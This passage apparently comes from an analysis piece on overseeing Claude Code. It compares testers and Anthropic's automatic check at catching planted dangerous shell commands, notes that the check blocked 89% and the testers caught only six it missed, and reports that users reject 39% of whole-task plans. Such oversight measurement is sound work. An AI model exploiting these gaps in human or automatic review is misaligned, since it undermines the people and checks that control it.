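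The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to promote its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 943 commands that the testers or the automatic check stopped, the testers caught only six that the check missed. A full comparison would also need to count how many safe commands each blocks.

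Users are far less agreeable when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may pay more attention to plans because they see fewer of them and find them easier to understand than shell commands. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so this rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch. Anthropic could measure this by planting faults in plans, as it did with commands.
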